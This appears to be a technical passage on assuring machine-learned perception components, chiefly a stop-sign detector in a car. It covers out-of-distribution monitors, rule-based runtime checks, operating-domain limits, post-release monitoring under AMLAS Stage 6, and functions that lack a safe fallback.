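Another kind of guard flags inputs unlike those the detector was trained on, so that the car can slow down or hand over to the driver. This guard needs a reference distribution, which describes what counts as familiar. The developers of SMIRK, the simulated braking system, could use all of their detector's training images for this, but an integrator can supply only its own images.

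The monitor can then check whether a scene resembles the integrator's data, but not whether the detector can handle it. If the supplier's photographs included plenty of snow and the integrator's included none, the monitor might raise alarms for snowy signs that the detector would have found. These false alarms are inconvenient but fairly safe. A missed alarm is more dangerous, and can occur if the monitor relies on the detector's internal features. If these features do not distinguish a faded stop sign from other red signs, the detector may misread the faded sign and the monitor may raise no alarm.

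Researchers often measure these monitors by FPR95. As *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) explains, they set the monitor to accept 95% of familiar inputs, then count the share of unfamiliar ones it wrongly accepts. *RUNA* (2025) reports these results for a monitor built on CLIP:

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| BDD-100K, a driving dataset | OpenImages | 9.95% |
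| BDD-100K | MS COCO | 16.85% |
| VOC, general photographs | MS COCO | 30.67% |

The last two rows use the same source of unfamiliar objects, but the error rate nearly doubles when the reference data changes. CLIP is also a pretrained model, so the integrator would be relying on a second model of uncertain origin to guard the first.

The 95% setting also produces many false alarms. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 objects on the road are unfamiliar. At an FPR95 of 10%, the monitor would flag 90 of them along with about 5,000 familiar ones, so fewer than one alarm in 50 would be genuine. A car that braked for every alarm would endanger the traffic behind it.

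A further weakness of monitors that examine individual objects is that they cannot catch a stop sign the detector missed, because they assess only what it has put a box around. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), a benchmark for such monitors, also counts unknown objects that are overlooked entirely. SMIRK's monitor was useful against false detections, where there is a box to reject, but the integrator should not expect the same benefit for missed signs. A monitor could examine the whole frame instead, but one small, faded sign hardly changes the frame.

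### Checks based on rules

Some monitors need no training data. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) turned a safety requirement into a rule that conventional software can check: the detector must report any pedestrian within 30 metres with confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. They tested the monitor in a driving simulator, with 100 ordinary runs and 100 made difficult by rain, glare, fog or hidden pedestrians.

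The detector failed in 31 of the difficult runs, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one run, glare hid a pedestrian the system had been tracking, and the monitor raised an alarm because a nearby person had apparently vanished. The two failures it missed were confident misclassifications, such as labelling a pedestrian a statue. The monitor raised no false alarms in the ordinary runs, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 3.6% per run.

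Catching 29 of 31 failures is encouraging, but the true catch rate could be between about 79% and 99%. The comparison also favours the monitor, because Yang and Wang counted failures largely by the same rule that the monitor checks. A similar rule for stop signs could flag a sign that appeared in the detector's output and then disappeared, but not one that the detector never reported, so it would complement the map rather than replace it.

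### Restricting where the system operates

The integrator can also avoid conditions for which it has little evidence. If the car switches the function off in heavy rain, thick fog and darkness, the number of combinations of conditions in DR5 falls from 1,728 to 648 (3 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 3). The integrator could also exclude snow, which is not on the list. Excluding conditions directly addresses the missing data, because the integrator can shrink the operating domain until its own images cover most of it.

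The car needs a way to detect when it is leaving that domain. A rain sensor and a light meter can do part of this without a learned model. They can't exclude damaged or half-hidden signs, because the car would have to detect such a sign before it could switch off. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest dividing the domain into smaller "micro-ODDs", each with its own conventional backup. For example, radar and emergency braking might suit dense traffic, while a fast road might need a longer view ahead and control of the car's speed. The component that selects the backup needs strong assurance too.

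### Monitoring after release

Stage 6 of AMLAS covers deployment. Engineers record their assumptions about the hardware, software and operating conditions in a deployment assumptions log, test the component in the real system, and argue that they will manage any later violation of those assumptions. In the stop-sign example, the car's computer needs a lighter version of the network, with weights stored at lower precision. Paterson and colleagues therefore repeat the verification tests on the car's own hardware.

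They distinguish two kinds of monitoring. Online monitoring checks the component against its safety requirements during use, and the system switches to another component or mode if the component does not meet them. Offline monitoring looks for changes that call the requirements themselves into question. For instance, when hospitals began using an AI system for prostate cancer diagnosis, engineers found that it could identify a cancer correctly but mark too little of the affected tissue, a hazard missing from the original analysis.

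Fleet data can reveal problems before an accident does. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend safety performance indicators, which measure whether smaller claims in the safety case still hold. For the detector, one indicator could be how often it misses a mapped sign or reports it late. A sudden rise in one town might mean the council has installed a new type of sign. The integrator can collect this evidence without the supplier's help, but it will not include signs that both the map and the detector miss.

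The Stage 6 process applies again whenever the component changes. Suppose the supplier releases a new version of its vision model and the integrator fine-tunes it on the same road images:

| Part of the safety case | After the supplier's update |
|---|---|
| Requirement on the whole vehicle | Stands, unless the new model introduces new hazards |
| Separate tests of the map | Stand |
| Checks on the integrator's own images | Stand, but the integrator must show again that the images are sufficient |
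| Tests of the detector | Need repeating on the car's hardware, with new images if the supplier could have obtained the old ones |
| Estimate of shared failures | Needs new measurements |
| Monitor that uses the detector's internal features | Needs new thresholds and tests |

The more the safety argument relies on the map and other conventional parts, the more of it still holds after a model update. If the car has two learned detectors, the integrator should avoid updating both at once, because it would lose its operating experience with each of them.

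### Functions with no safe fallback

All these protections need a way to recognise a failure in time and a safe way to respond. Yang and Wang list three responses: stop safely, switch to a backup, or continue in a reduced form, such as at lower speed. For a car approaching a junction at 30 mph, slowing down is usually a reasonable response to uncertainty. On a motorway, a sudden stop can cause an accident, and a driverless car has nobody to take over.

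Some medical functions are harder still. A medical device can sometimes respond safely by stopping treatment and calling a clinician, but a patient with sepsis may depend on the drug whose dose the model recommends. Too much or too little can be fatal, so there is no safe default dose. When a model decides which scans no doctor needs to read, a missed tumour produces the same output as a healthy scan, so an independent check would have to examine every scan the model cleared. That would remove much of the reason for using the model.

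Emergency braking for pedestrians is a last line of defence. If the detector misses a child who runs into the road, there may be no time for another layer to act. For a function like this, the model has to meet almost the whole safety target itself, and the integrator must either find enough evidence that it does or leave the function out of the product.
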